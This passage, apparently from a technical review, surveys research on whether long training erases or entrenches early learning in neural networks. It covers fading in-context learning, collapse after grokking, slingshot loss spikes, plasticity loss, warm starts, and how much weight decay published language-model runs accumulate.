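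The replacement was a hybrid. The network had memorised each character's label, but it could use this knowledge only when the label appeared in the context. The label could even be beside the wrong image. The hybrid still dominated in a run 16 times as long as the main one, and that network was right only 0.08% of the time when the label was missing from the context.

Both strategies use the same second layer, whose attention heads find a label in the context and copy it to the output. The first layer determines how those heads find the label. At first, its own heads link each label to the image before it, so the second layer can pick the label whose image matches the query. Later, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself, and the second layer picks the label that the network has memorised for that character.

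Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the second layer of the finished network. Except for those from very early in training, the checkpoints behaved almost as they had with their own second layer. When the researchers instead froze the first layer at a checkpoint, the network kept the strategy it had at that point. The change of strategy therefore happens almost entirely in the first layer.

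The shared part also helps explain why in-context learning appears even though it does not last. On sequences that only in-context learning could solve, a new network made almost no progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the finished network's second layer. In ordinary training, the slowly developing hybrid seems to supply this part, and in-context learning uses it first.

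Singh and colleagues condensed this into a toy model. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ measure how far the in-context circuit and the hybrid circuit are from complete, and let $a$ and $d$ be the weights that only the first and only the second of them uses. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (M_1 + \mu)\,M_2 + \alpha\,\|a\|^2\,\|d\|^2 .$$

The last term penalizes keeping both circuits. If $\mu = 0$, completing either circuit is enough to remove the loss, and the in-context circuit, which forms faster, stays permanently. If $\mu$ is positive, a complete in-context circuit leaves a small loss of $\mu M_2$, which training can remove only by building the hybrid. As $d$ grows, the last term drives $a$ to zero. With $\mu = 0.1$, the simulated in-context circuit forms, nearly completes and then disappears. While it lasts, the run has not reached its endpoint because a small loss remains.

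This suggested that in-context learning would persist if it had no disadvantage at the task. The researchers suspected that the disadvantage came from having to match the query to a different drawing of the same character. When they put an exact copy of the query image in the context, in-context learning persisted in the small network. It also persisted in a 12-layer network, but that result is weaker because the ordinary 12-layer run used for comparison had not fully lost the ability when it ended.

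### What this implies for language models

Neither study trained a language model. The closest test, in the 2023 paper, replaced the images with token embeddings from the LLaMA language models, which are lists of numbers that represent words and word fragments. In-context learning faded on all eight datasets built this way, and sooner than it had with images. But the network still had to label isolated items rather than read sentences. According to the 2025 paper, two 2024 studies reproduced the fading in other settings, one by Anand and colleagues and one by He and colleagues, who used modular arithmetic.

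Any fading may be slower in language models. Text contains many different words, some far more common than others, and both properties slowed the fading in the image task. Singh and colleagues suggest this is why nobody had documented the effect in large language models by 2023. Weight decay, which developers commonly use, may also slow the fading. However, a slower fade would be harder to notice, and the researchers worry most about small models trained for unusually long to make them cheap to run.

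Published checkpoints would allow a direct test. A commenter under *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* pointed to five runs each of two sizes of GPT-2, with different random seeds and 600 checkpoints. The commenter proposed comparing the models' abilities halfway through training and at the end. One could give each checkpoint prompts whose labels contradict what the model has learned. In the image task, such a test revealed the fading earlier than the standard test did.

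The same commenter noted that induction heads, the attention heads that usually support in-context learning, form at around the same point in training across a range of language models. This is evidence that in-context learning arises reliably, but it doesn't show whether the ability lasts.

### Collapse after grokking

Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a three-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits for 10 million steps, or 2 million passes through the data, without weight decay. Accuracy on new digits began to climb after about 100,000 steps and peaked at about 1 million, so a run stopped there would have looked like ordinary grokking. With further training, accuracy on new digits fell to about 50%, although the network still classified every training image correctly. They call this drop anti-grokking.

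Varma and colleagues induced ungrokking by removing part of the training data, whereas here the data stayed the same and the weight norm kept rising. In a second run with a weight-decay coefficient of 0.01, accuracy on new digits fell slightly from its peak and then stayed steady for a long time. The cumulative decay in that run was about 50, so weight decay had plenty of time to act. The collapse therefore seems to happen only when regularisation is weak or absent.

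The optimiser is a more likely cause than the kind of rounding error Prieto and colleagues described. When a network fits its data almost perfectly, its gradients are tiny, but Adam-type optimisers divide each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so the weights can keep moving at close to the usual speed. This remains a conjecture, because Prakash and Martin did not repeat the experiment with another optimiser. Rounding error is unlikely because the network trained on squared error, which involves no softmax, and used 64-bit arithmetic.

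Prakash and Martin (2026) extended the work in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. With smaller starting weights, the digit network's average accuracy on new images fell from 89% in its best phase to 62% in the collapse. They also trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113. Its average accuracy on held-out sums fell from 97% to 68%, which is still far above the less than 1% expected from guessing, although their abstract describes a collapse "back to chance". They do not give the weight decay for this run, so the run is weak evidence about what a regulariser would do.

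The addition network seems to have kept its general circuit after the collapse rather than simply going back to memorising. The same six frequencies were the strongest in its input layer before and after, though each one's share of the layer's power fell from between 10% and 22% at the peak to about 2%. When Prakash and Martin averaged the logits over all sums, the right answer still had the highest average. These results suggest that other weights had grown large enough to interfere with the circuit.

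Their explanation centres on a few extremely large weights. To detect these weights, they shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern, and check whether the result still differs from a matrix of ordinary random numbers. They call the outliers that remain after shuffling "correlation traps". The traps multiplied as accuracy collapsed, but it is not clear that they caused the collapse, since the run with weight decay also developed some and lost little accuracy. The two papers also report different counts for the digit network at its peak, with one trap per layer in the 2025 table and none in the 2026 table.

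*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in a GPT-2 network set up to grok. It uses the same trap measure, so it adds little independent support for the explanation, though the fall in accuracy does not depend on that measure. It also finds that weight decay reduces the late fall in accuracy in the digit network without eliminating it. Prakash and Martin report unusual weight statistics in OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but they offer no evidence that those models lost any ability during training.

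### Slingshots

Some late changes come in cycles. Thilak, Littwin and Zhai (2022) found in *The Slingshot Mechanism* that, very late in training with Adam-type optimisers, the last layer's weights grow rapidly, the training loss spikes, and the weights level off before the cycle repeats. In grokking tasks, test accuracy often jumps at the spikes. They considered this a useful bias of these optimisers.

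More recent work traces the spikes to rounding error. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the correct answer's logit is

$$-\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}},$$

where $m$ is the correct answer's lead over the others. The true value is never zero, but in 32-bit arithmetic the rounding that Prieto and colleagues described makes it exactly zero once $m$ passes about 17.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) explains how rounding in the loss calculation produces repeated loss spikes. While an example's lead is above the threshold, its gradient is rounded to zero, and Adam's running average of squared gradients decays. When the lead drops below the threshold, the gradient returns. Adam divides it by the square root of that average, which is now very small, and takes a step large enough to make the loss spike. The spike raises the average again, and the cycle restarts. The spikes disappeared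 when the loss calculation no longer rounded the gradient to zero.

*Grokking or Glitching* (2026) also attributes slingshots to rounding error but proposes a different mechanism. It argues that once examples of the same class produce nearly identical activity inside the network, the error inflates that activity.

According to the first of these accounts, slingshots need both rounding error and an optimiser that amplifies its effects. Weight decay does not cause them, but it affects whether they help. In the networks studied in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, when weight decay already controlled the weight norm, the spikes only slowed grokking and made it less successful.

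A run that leaves a plateau through a slingshot might therefore have stayed there if the computer had stored its numbers more precisely. Slingshots probably matter less when language models train on varied text, because the next word is rarely certain enough for the correct answer to gain such a large lead. They also can't explain the collapse in the digit network, which used squared error.

### How to tell that a run has reached its endpoint

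A flat curve is weak evidence that a solution has settled, because the wait for the next change can be much longer than the run so far. Training the 500,000-step image networks or the newly grokked digit network for 10% longer would have revealed little.

A falling learning rate can also flatten the curve. In the 12-layer networks, the learning rate fell to about 1% of its peak by step 50 million, but slowly enough for the change of strategy to continue.

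Measuring the weight norm can reveal changes that accuracy does not. If weight decay is still shrinking the weights, the run is still moving through the zero-loss set. In the digit network without weight decay, the norm was still rising at peak accuracy, so measuring it would have shown that the run had not settled. Neither paper on in-context learning reports the norm over time. However, a constant norm doesn't prove that a run has settled, because the run can pause near a ridge or, like Varma and colleagues' stuck run, on a long plateau.

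Briefly disturbing a settled run can show whether it is stable. If the hypothesis in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* is right, the run should recover from any nudge too weak to push it over a ridge. Li, Lyu and Arora ran such a test on trained image classifiers. Lin and Wang briefly changed weight decay before their networks had generalised, so they tested sensitivity on the way to a solution. The studies of fading in-context learning and of collapse after grokking did not include a test of stability. A run that recovers may still have a better solution elsewhere, as the run at (0, 1) in the three-factor model does.

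Seeds can agree on a solution that further training then changes. In the image task, every seed developed in-context learning and later lost it, so agreement at the peak would not have shown that training had reached its final solution. Starting runs from competing solutions and checking whether they converge on the same one is more informative.

Singh and colleagues came closest to doing this in their two-layer networks. Ordinary runs learned in context first and then moved to the hybrid. Other networks trained first on sequences that only the hybrid could solve. When these networks switched to ordinary sequences, those with a fully formed hybrid kept it and never developed in-context learning. In a further run, the researchers stopped the first-layer heads from attending to the previous item, which prevented in-context learning, and the hybrid still developed at nearly its usual pace. Runs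 with three different histories therefore reached the same strategy, though the researchers compared the networks' behaviour and not their weights.

No comparable test exists for the collapse after grokking. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) predicts that the collapse will show hysteresis, meaning a network's state would depend on the direction from which it reached its current conditions. The paper does not test this prediction, and its runs stop at 50,000 steps, long before any collapse.

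Even for in-context learning, the apparent endpoint may be specific to the simplest networks. Singh and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers that included the non-attention layers found in language models. When these networks saw only five images of each character, in-context learning faded and then came back. The researchers could not easily tell what such networks would finally settle on, and they limited their main analysis to attention-only networks.

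## Can early training make a network harder to change later?

A network can replace an early solution with a later one only if it can still learn. Researchers call this ability plasticity, and long training sometimes reduces it. If plasticity falls far enough, more training will preserve early differences instead of erasing them.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, define plasticity loss as a decline in how much a network can improve on new data within a fixed amount of training. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task destroys skill at an old one. According to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), a network can lose the ability to fit new training data, or it can fit the data but do worse on unseen examples. The second problem is easy to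 miss because the training loss looks normal.

The usual modern reference on plasticity loss is a 2024 paper by Dohare and colleagues. They used tasks built from handwritten digits and, according to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, found that plasticity loss tends to appear after long training on changing data, and sooner in smaller networks.

### How a network loses plasticity

One cause is units that stop responding, like the idle neuron in Vardi and colleagues' example. Researchers also count dormant units, whose average activity is a tiny fraction of their layer's average. Dohare and colleagues proposed giving such units fresh random weights from time to time. *FIRE* (2026), a paper on partly resetting a network's weights, notes that linear networks don't lose plasticity. Like Mutlu's result with a modified ReLU, this suggests that the nonlinear units are part of the problem.

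Growing weights are another cause. In a network with normalisation layers, multiplying the weights by a constant $c$ leaves the output unchanged but divides the gradient by $c$. An SGD step is then $c$ times smaller, while the weights it acts on are $c$ times larger, so the relative change shrinks by $c^2$. Adam's steps have roughly the same size whatever the gradient, so there the relative change shrinks only by $c$. This gives the effective learning rate,

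$$\tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|^2}\ \text{ for SGD}, \qquad \tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|}\ \text{ for Adam}.$$

If the weight norm triples while the programmed learning rate stays the same, the effective learning rate falls to one ninth of its value under SGD and one third under Adam. Weight decay shrinks old weights and also helps preserve plasticity by keeping the norm from growing.

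A network's features can also stop changing, as in the lazy mode that Kumar and colleagues proposed to explain grokking. Once the network fits its data with its existing features, the gradients shrink and do little to improve those features. If the features came from early training, the network keeps using them.

Other possible causes include a very sharp loss landscape, where small changes to the weights greatly change the loss. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that plasticity loss is especially severe when a network must predict numbers with a large constant offset, as can happen in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards.

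### Early defects in the data

Animals have critical periods, early stages of life in which a temporary defect, such as a clouded eye, does permanent damage. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Achille, Rovere and Soatto looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They trained networks on blurred pictures for a while and then on sharp ones. These networks never did as well as networks trained on sharp pictures from the start.

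Networks trained first on white noise had milder lasting damage than networks trained first on blurred pictures, even though noise contains no information about the original pictures and blurred versions contain some. A network trained on blurred pictures wrongly learns that images have no fine detail. The damage therefore came mainly from what the network learned early, rather than from the training time it lost.

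The effect also appeared when the learning rate was constant, so a falling rate can't be its only cause. The team linked it to Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes to the weights alter a network's predictions. Networks were most sensitive to defects when their Fisher information was high. The damaged networks also ended up with more of it, which the team attributed to the networks having to memorise labels case by case.

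### Early and late weight decay

In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) tested whether weight decay has a critical period too. They trained an 18-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, switching weight decay on or off at different times. With weight decay throughout, the test error was about 5%. Switching it off after pass 100 made no measurable difference. Leaving it out for the first 50 passes raised the final error to 7%, even though the remaining 150 passes used weight decay.

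They also applied weight decay for only 50 passes and compared the result with no weight decay at all. It improved accuracy by 1.92 points when it started at the first pass, 1.39 points when it started at pass 25, and only 0.24 points when it started at pass 50. Randomly cropping and flipping the images, another way to improve generalisation, helped about equally whenever they applied it.

The networks' weights kept changing after each switch, so the networks were not stuck. Golatkar and colleagues conclude that early weight decay steers a run into a region with many equally good solutions, so it hardly matters which one the run reaches. The pattern held for a second architecture, for the harder CIFAR-100 images, and without normalisation layers. Fisher information doesn't yet explain the pattern. A higher early peak in Fisher information went with better generalisation in these experiments,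 but higher Fisher information went with worse generalisation in the blurring experiments.

These results seem to conflict with grokking, where weight decay is still changing how the network behaves long after it has fitted its training data. The table compares the image classifier with Nanda and colleagues' addition network. The cumulative decay figures are calculated from the published settings.

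| | Addition modulo 113 | CIFAR-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | about 3,800 | 50,000 |
| Steps | 40,000 | about 78,000 |
| Passes through the data | 40,000 | 200 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 throughout | 0.1, falling 3% per pass |
| Weight-decay coefficient | 1 | 0.0005 |
| Cumulative decay, whole run | 40 | about 0.65 |
| Cumulative decay, later part | 12.6 between memorising and the end of cleanup | about 0.14 after pass 50, 0.03 after pass 100 |

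The classifier took more steps than the addition network, so the number of steps can't explain the difference. The classifier's optimiser used momentum, which carries each gradient over into later steps and makes the gradient's total effect about ten times larger. Even if we multiply the classifier's figures by ten to account for this, weight decay had far less time to act late in its run than in the addition network's.

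Because the learning rate fell during training, most of the weight decay happened early. About 78% of the classifier's cumulative decay came in the first 50 passes and more than 95% in the first 100. Switching weight decay off after pass 100 therefore removed less than 5% of the total, so it isn't surprising that accuracy stayed the same. The team found similar results when they cut the learning rate tenfold every 60 passes, but that schedule also concentrates the decay early, with about 90% in the first 60 passes.

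The amount of decay explains only part of the pattern. The window that began at pass 25 received less than half as much decay as the earliest window but produced almost three-quarters of its gain. The window that began at pass 50 received about a fifth as much decay and produced only an eighth of the gain. A constant learning rate would have separated the effect of timing from that of the amount of decay. Golatkar and colleagues tried one, but at a rate of 0.001 the test error almost doubled and the comparison was inconclusive.

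The amount of data also matters. The image classifier got 93% of new images right even when weight decay came too late, so better regularisation could add only about two points. The addition network's memorised solution failed on new sums, so a late change could improve it much more. Power and colleagues found that the delay in grokking largely disappears with more data, which also removes the long period in which late weight decay could make a visible difference.

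Grokking may also have an early sensitive period. When Lin and Wang briefly changed weight decay, this affected which solution the network learned mainly if the change came early. In their parity-matching runs, throughout the plateau, the weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value when the network first fit the training data, so a growing norm can't explain why later changes had less effect.

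Even so, a network can later lose a solution it learned early. Networks lost the general circuit in Varma and colleagues' ungrokking experiments, where weight decay had time to act and the alternative solution clearly needed smaller weights.

### Warm starts

Early training can have lasting effects even when the data is not defective. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on a random half of the data and then on all of it. These warm-started networks fitted the training data as well as networks trained on all the data from random weights, but they usually did worse on new images.

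With Adam, an 18-layer network scored 74.4% on CIFAR-10 after a warm start and 78.0% after a fresh one. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 35.0% and 41.4%. On an easier set of house-number photographs, they were almost identical, at 93.5% and 93.6%. Warm-starting did no significant harm to logistic regression, which has a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. This matches the result for linear regression with weight decay.

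A few passes over half the data were enough to lower the network's final test accuracy. When Ash and Adams instead added 1,000 images at a time and trained to convergence after each addition, the accuracy gap between networks that kept their earlier weights and networks trained from scratch grew with each round.

Most of these runs used a constant learning rate of 0.001 and no data augmentation, so their accuracy was well below what the same architecture can reach. Das and colleagues also found that low learning rates preserve the effects of the starting weights. In a wider search over learning rates and batch sizes, some warm-started networks did match fresh ones. Their final weights had little correlation with the weights from the first stage, so the early training had been erased, but they took about as long to train as the fresh ones.

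A penalty on the squared weights helped both kinds of network but didn't close the gap. What did close it was a single intervention called shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, every weight $\theta_i$ becomes

$$\theta_i \leftarrow s\,\theta_i + p_i,$$

where $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 and $p_i$ is a small random disturbance. With $s = 0.6$, networks that received new images in rounds matched fresh starts and trained much faster.

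Ash and Adams attribute the benefit to more balanced gradients. After a warm start, new images produce much larger gradients than images the network has already fitted. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident, which raises the loss on the old images and brings the two sets of gradients closer in size. In a simple ReLU network, shrinking doesn't change which class the network picks. Early learning can therefore persist partly because the network is too confident about its old examples. Over-confident outputs similarly delayed grokking in Prieto and colleagues' experiments.

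### Restoring the ability to learn

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* that grokking and recovery from a bad early stage depend on the same process. A grokking network has to overwrite features from its random start, and a warm-started network has to overwrite features it learned earlier. Both need updates that are large relative to the weights.

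To test this, they trained one-layer transformers on 20% of the addition table modulo 117 for a million steps. They regularly rescaled the weights of some networks to their original norm and let the norm change freely in the others. The rescaled networks grokked quickly and consistently across seeds, although their weights did not shrink. The others needed strong weight decay to do the same. This suggests that weight decay speeds up grokking partly by keeping the effective learning rate high.

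Lyle and colleagues trained networks at a learning rate too low for grokking and raised it later. Raising it to 0.01 caused grokking even after several hundred thousand steps, while raising it to 0.001 did not. So these networks could still move away from the memorised solution after a long early stage without grokking. This is evidence against a fixed critical period, at least for small networks on arithmetic.

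A high effective learning rate was not always enough for a network to generalise. With normalisation layers added, the networks with rescaled weights no longer generalised. The layers made the inputs to attention so large that each position attended to very few others, which made training difficult. Applying weight decay to the layers' scale parameters fixed the problem. Large updates therefore change the features, but the network must also be able to reach a good solution from there.

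The same method worked for warm starts. The team trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on 10%, 50% or 100% of the images for 70 passes, then on all of them for another 70, with five seeds. When they held the weight norm steady and raised the learning rate again at the start of the second stage, all three groups reached the same final accuracy. Raising the learning rate without controlling the norm left a gap in accuracy, because the weights had grown during the first stage, so the same updates changed the features less.

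Golatkar and colleagues argued that a higher effective learning rate helps only during the critical period. But when their window at pass 50 began, the learning rate had already fallen to about a fifth of its starting value, and the rate kept falling. They never tested a return to the original rate, so the two studies are compatible. A critical period may last only while the learning rate stays high, and raising the rate may reopen it.

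But a high learning rate disrupts what the network has learned, so training still has to end with a lower one. When the team repeatedly raised the rate in systems learning Atari games, some improved and others became unstable. Stopping the increases partway through and finishing at a low rate worked better.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning in language models

Language models are usually pretrained on general text and then fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller, more specific dataset. In 2021, *Scaling Laws for Transfer* compared models pretrained on text and then fine-tuned on Python code with models trained only on Python code. Pretraining helped when there was little code to train on, but it could hurt performance when there was a lot, an effect the paper called ossification. Ash and Adams had earlier found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Starting from a network trained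 on another dataset often helped when the new dataset was small, but training from scratch was frequently better when it was large.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that more pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, even with ordinary amounts of fine-tuning data. They used checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. The model kept improving as it pretrained on more tokens (words or pieces of words). But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction-following than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Overall, it performed only as well as a checkpoint with half its pretraining. Models with 7 billion weights did not show this effect up to 3 trillion tokens.

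The team's explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model easier to damage. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, models with more pretraining lost more of their ability. They worked out why for a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. If feature $n$ has strength $\sigma_n$, the network has $d$ features and the noise has size $\gamma$, then learning feature $n$ changes the loss of the disturbed network by at least

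$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n .$$

Learning the $n$th feature lowers the loss by $\sigma_n^2$, but the noise then disturbs one more feature, which raises the loss by $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$. Strong early features still lower the loss overall. Once $\sigma_n$ falls below $2d\gamma^2$, each additional feature raises the disturbed network's loss. Because late features cause this increase, greater fragility in this model is different from early training becoming entrenched.

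Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the effect mainly to the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining. They describe overtrained models as more plastic, meaning they take up new features and lose old ones more readily. Theory and earlier experiments suggest that gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ tends to settle where the sharpness of the loss is about $2/\eta$, so lowering the rate lets training move into sharper regions. There, the same fine-tuning step changes more of what the model has learned.

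SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and Apertus (8 billion) help separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the token count, because their developers kept the rate constant for most of pretraining. In both models, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once it fell. In SmolLM3, the loss of old abilities after fine-tuning also rose sharply at that point. Rofin and colleagues do not claim that the falling rate caused this loss of abilities.

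Springer and colleagues had tried to remove this confound by pretraining small models separately on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero each time. Sensitivity still rose with the token count. But a longer run on this schedule also spends more steps at each low learning rate, which might make the model sharper. The part of SmolLM3's training with a constant learning rate is therefore better evidence on whether extra tokens do harm by themselves, and it suggests that they do little.

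Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues instead measured how well a model could learn a new language. They trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. At first, extra training usually helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model got worse at it, the smallest after a single cycle.

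The onset of decline followed approximately

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83},$$

where $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and $P$ the number of weights. Extended to larger models, the formula puts the onset at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion weights and 9 trillion for 7 billion. Both figures fit Springer and colleagues' results, but the larger one extrapolates more than twentyfold in model size, and the two studies measured different abilities. The losses were also small, a matter of a few per cent at most for the larger models.

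Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of language were not the only cause. After 475 billion tokens of the mixture, the largest of the three, which had 27 million weights, was learning worse than at its first test. When the languages came in turn, this happened after 320 billion tokens. The difference agrees with the finding in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* that gradual changes in the data do less harm than sudden ones.

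None of the usual causes tracked the decline in every model. In the 106-million-weight model, the average size of the weights fell between cycles 8 and 20 while the model got worse at learning Vietnamese. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant, yet in the 12-million-weight model, which declined more, the share of dormant units did not rise after cycle 5. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used the common weight-decay coefficient of 0.1. They cite 2026 work by Han and colleagues in which stronger weight decay made models better at later learning, though it raised the pretraining loss.

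### When extra training entrenches early history

Extra training is most likely to make an early difference harder to undo when the learning rate has already fallen, the weights have grown, and the early solution fits the new data well enough to leave only weak gradients. The warm-started networks trained at a low learning rate met all or most of these conditions. More steps of the same kind probably would not have helped them, because each step changed their features so little.

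Extra steps at a high effective learning rate are more likely to erase the difference left by early training, especially if weight decay or the loss favours another solution. When the early solution is nearly as good as the alternative, as in Golatkar and colleagues' classifiers, the difference may persist simply because little in training favours the alternative.

For a language model, the effect of extra tokens therefore depends on where they fall in the learning-rate schedule. Extending a stretch at a constant high rate gives training more opportunity to replace early features than extending the final stretch, when the rate is falling. A longer final stretch may also leave the model more fragile in fine-tuning. The language-model experiments compare checkpoints or models with different amounts of training, and none gave two runs different early data and then followed both. They can't show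 whether an early preference or belief becomes harder to remove as pretraining continues, even if learning a new language does become slower.

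## Do frontier runs last long enough to erase their early history?

The addition networks of Nanda and colleagues had lost their memorised answers by step 14,000. Large language models train for hundreds of thousands of steps, but each step usually applies much less weight decay. Measured by cumulative weight decay, some published language-model runs are shorter than the addition networks needed and others are longer.

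### How much of an old weight remains

Write $C_t$ for the cumulative decay up to step $t$, and $u_t$ for the optimiser's update at that step, before multiplying by the learning rate. A weight at the end of a run of $T$ steps is then

$$\theta_T \approx e^{-C_T}\,\theta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{-(C_T-C_t)}\,\eta_t\,u_t .$$

The first term is what remains of the random starting value. If no gradient acts on the weight, every $u_t$ is zero and the weight shrinks to $e^{-C_T}$ of its starting value. A cumulative decay $C_T$ of 1 leaves 37%, 5 leaves 0.7%, and 10 leaves less than 0.005%. The second term adds up the updates, each shrunk by the decay that came after it.

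*How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) describes the weights as a moving average of recent updates. The average reaches back about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay coefficient. That is 1,000 steps for the addition networks and about 33,000 for a language model with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1.

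They also prove that two AdamW runs give the same outputs at every step if they have the same product of learning rate and weight decay throughout and the same ratio of learning rate to starting weight size (a small constant inside the optimiser has to scale too). The proof applies to networks whose output doesn't change when all the weights are multiplied by a constant. Language models only partly have this property.

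### The arithmetic for published runs

Cumulative decay is the number of steps times the average learning rate times the weight-decay coefficient. On a half-cosine schedule, the average rate is midway between the highest and lowest rates.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the training schedule for Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents two models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) lists the settings for the institute's earlier OLMo-1B. The comparison also includes research runs of an 8-billion-weight model from *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs* (2025) and a six-layer model from *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026).

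| Run | Steps | Peak learning rate | Average learning rate | Weight decay | Cumulative decay | Left of an unmaintained weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 40,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 40 | 1 part in 10¹⁷ |
| OLMo-1B | 477,000 | 0.0004 | 0.00022 | 0.1 | 10.5 | 1 part in 36,000 |
| Llama 3 405B | 1,200,000 | 0.00008 | 0.00004 | 0.1 (assumed) | 4.8 | 1 part in 130 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 1,414,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00015 | 0.1 (assumed) | 21 | 1 part in 2 billion |
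| Olmo 3 32B | 656,000 | 0.0006 | 0.00035 | 0.1 (assumed) | 23 | 1 part in 10 billion |
| 8B research run | 24,000 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.1 | 6 | 1 part in 400 |
| Six-layer research run | 170,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.1 | 5 | 1 part in 160 |

The step counts for the OLMo and Olmo 3 models are the tokens in the run divided by the tokens in a batch. The three rows marked "assumed" use the customary weight decay coefficient of 0.1. Meta reports this value for the smaller runs it used to plan the 405B model, and *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) gives it as the standard default. If a developer used 0.05, its cumulative decay would be half the figure in the table.

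The 24,000-step run has more cumulative decay than the 1.2-million-step run of Llama 3 405B, because its peak learning rate is more than 60 times as high. Larger models tend to be trained at lower learning rates. Meta used a peak of 0.0003 for the 8B Llama 3 model, 0.00015 for the 70B and 0.00008 for the 405B. At a fixed weight-decay coefficient, each step therefore shrinks the old weights about four times as much in the smallest of these models as in the largest. Wang and Aitchison recommend raising the coefficient as the learning rate falls with model size, which would cancel this difference.

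In the addition networks, the general circuit began to form at a cumulative decay of 1.4, and cleanup ran from 9.4 to 14. Every language model in the table passed 1.4, and the two Olmo 3 models passed 14. OLMo-1B ended in the middle of the cleanup range, and Llama 3 405B ended well short of it. These comparisons are rough, but they make it hard to claim either that all large runs are too short for a slow phase or that all complete one.

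The decay also comes early in the run. Llama 3 405B still had about 3.9 of its 4.8 units of decay to come after the first tenth of training, so a weight present at that point and not maintained afterward would end at 2% of its size. A weight left unmaintained from the halfway point would end at 40%, and one from the three-quarter mark at 87%. For OLMo-1B, the halfway and three-quarter figures are 8% and 50%. Weight decay therefore had time to remove unused remnants of the first weeks of training, but much less time to remove anything that appeared in the second half.

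### What the figures leave out

A weight that still serves some purpose keeps receiving gradient, and this can hold it in place indefinitely. Under AdamW the balance is easy to calculate. If $r$ is a weight's average gradient divided by the typical size of its gradient, the weight settles near

$$\theta^* = \frac{r}{\lambda}$$

Adam divides out the overall size of the gradient, so a weight's ability to resist decay depends on how consistently its gradient points one way. To hold a weight at 0.01 with a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, the average gradient needs to be only a thousandth of the gradient's typical size. With the addition networks' coefficient of 1, it needs to be a hundredth. A circuit that is only slightly useful can therefore survive in a language model when stronger decay would have removed it.

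Normalised layers also change what cumulative decay means. Nanda and colleagues left them out, so shrinking a weight in their network directly weakened what it computed. Language models have normalisation almost everywhere, so decay instead reduces the old weights' share in the direction of the weight vector as new updates replace them. Cumulative decay still measures this replacement, but a circuit can survive it if the new updates rebuild the same direction.

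Some recent models are trained with Muon instead of AdamW. Muon evens out each update across the directions of a whole weight matrix, while AdamW rescales the update to each weight separately. You can calculate cumulative decay the same way for both, but the balance between decay and gradient is different, so equal cumulative decay need not mean equal forgetting.

And high cumulative decay doesn't guarantee a change of solution, as the stalled arithmetic run of Varma and colleagues showed.

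OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers of closed frontier models do not publish these settings. Their runs may fall within the range in the table, but a developer that changed the optimiser or the weight decay could be far outside it. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* reports models of about 1.5 billion weights trained with decay coefficients from 0 to 1. The lowest pretraining loss came at either the usual 0.1 or a higher value, depending on the regime. A developer may therefore have no obvious reason to avoid a decay several times the usual value.

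### One pass through the data

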